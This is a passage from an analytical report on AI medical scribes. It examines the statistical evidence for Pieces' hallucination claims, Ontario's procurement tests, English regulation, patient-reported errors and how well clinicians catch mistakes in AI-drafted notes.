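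3. A physician reviews the flagged summaries and corrects any severe hallucinations.

This is a sensible way to find errors, but proving that they are extremely rare takes a very large sample. If a share *p* of summaries contain a severe hallucination, the chance of finding none in *n* random summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a reviewer who finds no errors needs a sample large enough to make that chance 5% or less:

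$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support a claimed rate of 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000 in total to support the same claim.

Pieces had enough summaries, since 300,000 is less than 6% of its 5.4 million. But its physicians review only the summaries that the adversarial model flags. If they confirm no severe hallucinations, the summaries may be very accurate, or the model may have missed the errors. If the whole process detects only a share *d* of severe hallucinations, the required sample grows to about 3/(*pd*).

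| Severe hallucinations the process detects | Summaries needed, with none found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 |
| 25% | 1,200,000 |

Measuring *d* is hard when errors are so rare. At the advertised limit, 300,000 summaries would contain about three severe hallucinations, too few to show how often the model catches them. Pieces could plant errors, but these are often easier to find than natural ones. It could also have physicians read summaries that the model passed, but at five minutes each, 300,000 would take 25,000 hours. The company's earlier limit of 0.1% is much easier to test, because the test would require only about 3,000 error-free summaries.

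False alarms would add to the physicians' work. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of 300,000 summaries, physicians would have to review about 3,000 sound ones to find at most three severe hallucinations.

The calculation also assumes that each summary is an independent test. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries per patient. Successive summaries of the same patient probably share much of their content, so 300,000 summaries provide less evidence than they would if each covered a different patient.

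In its replies to the press, Pieces did not say how many summaries it had reviewed or give the adversarial model's detection rate. Its claim could be true, but a hospital would need both numbers to judge it.

### Ontario's two test consultations

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes itself to create a list of approved products that health-care providers can buy. It gave every bidding vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes the vendors sent back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, dated 12 May 2026, describes what the evaluators found in the notes of the 20 approved vendors.

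| Error | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or "no masses found" | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed mental health issues or key details about them in both tests | 6 of 20 |

All 20 made at least one of these kinds of error. The invented "no masses found" may be the most dangerous, because another doctor could take it as an examination result and decide not to repeat the examination.

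These are shares of vendors, not notes. Each vendor submitted two notes, so the 12 vendors that recorded a wrong drug did so in 12 to 24 of the 40 notes, or 30% to 60%. Mental health details were missing from 23 of the 40, because 11 vendors missed them in one test and six in both. All vendors used the same recordings, so if one recording contained a drug name that is easy to mishear, that name alone could explain why all 12 vendors recorded a wrong drug.

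Two consultations are also too few to show that the 11 vendors with no fabrications rarely fabricate. A scribe that fabricates something in a quarter of its notes would still have a 56% chance (0.75²) of fabricating nothing in either test.

The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises, and Supply Ontario never watched the scribes work. The vendors signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor general warns that a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the result. Submitting the best of several attempts would have made a product look more accurate than it is, though there is no evidence that any vendor reran a recording or altered a note.

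### Four per cent of the score

The errors had little effect on which vendors won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a vendor with average scores could have received zero for accuracy and still passed with 393.

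The auditor general recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum for future purchases but rejected the extra weight, arguing that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave accuracy enough importance. This defence is weak because vendors met the mandatory requirements by attesting that they complied. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use AI scribes make a broader criticism. They consider Supply Ontario's reliance on unverified vendor information a more important finding than the hallucinations.

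Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred while officials were evaluating the scribes, not during medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The notes from those evaluations could not have harmed a patient, but such tests are meant to predict how a product will perform with patients, and Supply Ontario approved the products that made the errors.

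The age of the tests is a better reason for caution. The purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the tests were probably more than a year old when the audit appeared. Vendors may have changed their models since then, making them more or less accurate. The audit is therefore better evidence of how Ontario chose its scribes than of how accurate they are now.

### Regulation and patients' reports in England

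The auditor general cited the UK as an example of tighter control. In April 2025, NHS England told health organisations to use only scribes registered with the MHRA as Class I medical devices. But this rule didn't guarantee an independent test of accuracy, because only devices in Class IIa or higher need certification by an outside body.

The position changed on 29 July 2026, when the MHRA published guidance exempting scribes that only summarise consultations from the rules for medical devices. The exemption also covers products that draft discharge summaries from the patient's record for a clinician to review. However, an otherwise identical scribe counts as a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis". A product that saves notes without a clinician's review and orders tests by itself also counts as a device.

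In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules depending on how vendors market them. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argue that the MHRA's decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

England still has some safeguards. Suppliers must meet a clinical safety standard whether or not their product is a medical device, and NHS England tells organisations to audit notes regularly, using data they collect independently of the manufacturer. It also keeps a registry of self-certified suppliers, but it checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse the suppliers.

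Some errors get past both these safeguards and the clinicians. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, describes several patients who found errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who also worked in health care, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and later heard that it was a typo.

In August, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* relayed more cases from the watchdog. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, so the patient believed they had the damage. Another recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. The Prozac advice contradicts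 the article's claim that nobody was misled by a hallucinated fact, since the scribe made it up.

Healthwatch England collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so the stories can't show how common such errors are. One person found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. The stories show that patients can be useful checkers, because they were present at the consultation. But patients can't correct notes they never see, and many would not recognise a wrong drug name or test result.

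Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, and 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the content for accuracy.

### How many errors clinicians catch

Such a commitment is worth less if clinicians overlook most errors when they check. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting errors in some AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

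Clinicians did somewhat better in the CARE study, where they removed or rewrote 47% of hallucinated sentences without help from flags. Because they were reviewing summaries for a study, they may have read more carefully than they would on a busy ward. A doctor who has just seen the patient remembers the conversation, but may also read what they expect instead of what is written.

CREOLA's notes had about 19 major hallucinations per 100. If clinicians caught a quarter to a third of them, 12 to 14 would remain. If they caught them at the rate in the CARE study, about 10 would remain.

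Surveys can't fill this gap, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, included 141 respondents who used an AI scribe. Of these, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Even so, 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones.

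Reviewers also disagree about which errors matter. In the hospital trial that Stanford (2026) describes, one AI-written summary mentioned a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the nine-day treatment course was already complete and that the oral drugs were to prevent an unrelated problem. A physician thought the summary was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

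Careful review is also slow. If reviewing every note took almost 14 minutes, as finding one missing diagnosis did in the audit of three scribes, the products would no longer save time.

### Sign-offs and automatic checks

None of these authorities has made either a recorded sign-off or an automatic check against the source a general requirement.

| | Texas settlement | Ontario's approved list | Guidance in England |
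|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of accuracy | Disclosure of how Pieces calculates advertised metrics, or an outside audit | Two simulated consultations, with no pass mark | Suppliers' own evidence, plus local audits |
| Clinician review | Pieces must explain to staff how far they can rely on its products | Guidelines tell doctors to review notes | Users must review and approve output |
| Recorded sign-off | Not required | Not required, though the auditor general recommends it | Not specified |
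| Automatic check against the source | Not required | Not required | Not specified |

England comes closest to requiring a sign-off. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, holds users responsible for approving any AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for patient care. In Ontario, the auditor general recommended that AI scribes make users confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed, but has committed only to exploring with vendors whether future purchases could include this feature.

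A sign-off would show who approved a note, but a doctor can click a button without reading anything. The sign-off would be more useful if the software also recorded whether the doctor changed the text. Suppose an audit finds errors in 30% of a scribe's notes, and doctors sign 90% of its notes unchanged. Then at least 20% of all notes went into the record with an error, even if doctors confirmed that they had checked every note.

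Three runs of the automatic omission check that Fox and colleagues tested would cost about 14 cents a note, but on real notes it flagged 44% of those in which their audit had found no error. An authority that required automatic checks would therefore need to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and test each check against both on notes from the scribe in question.
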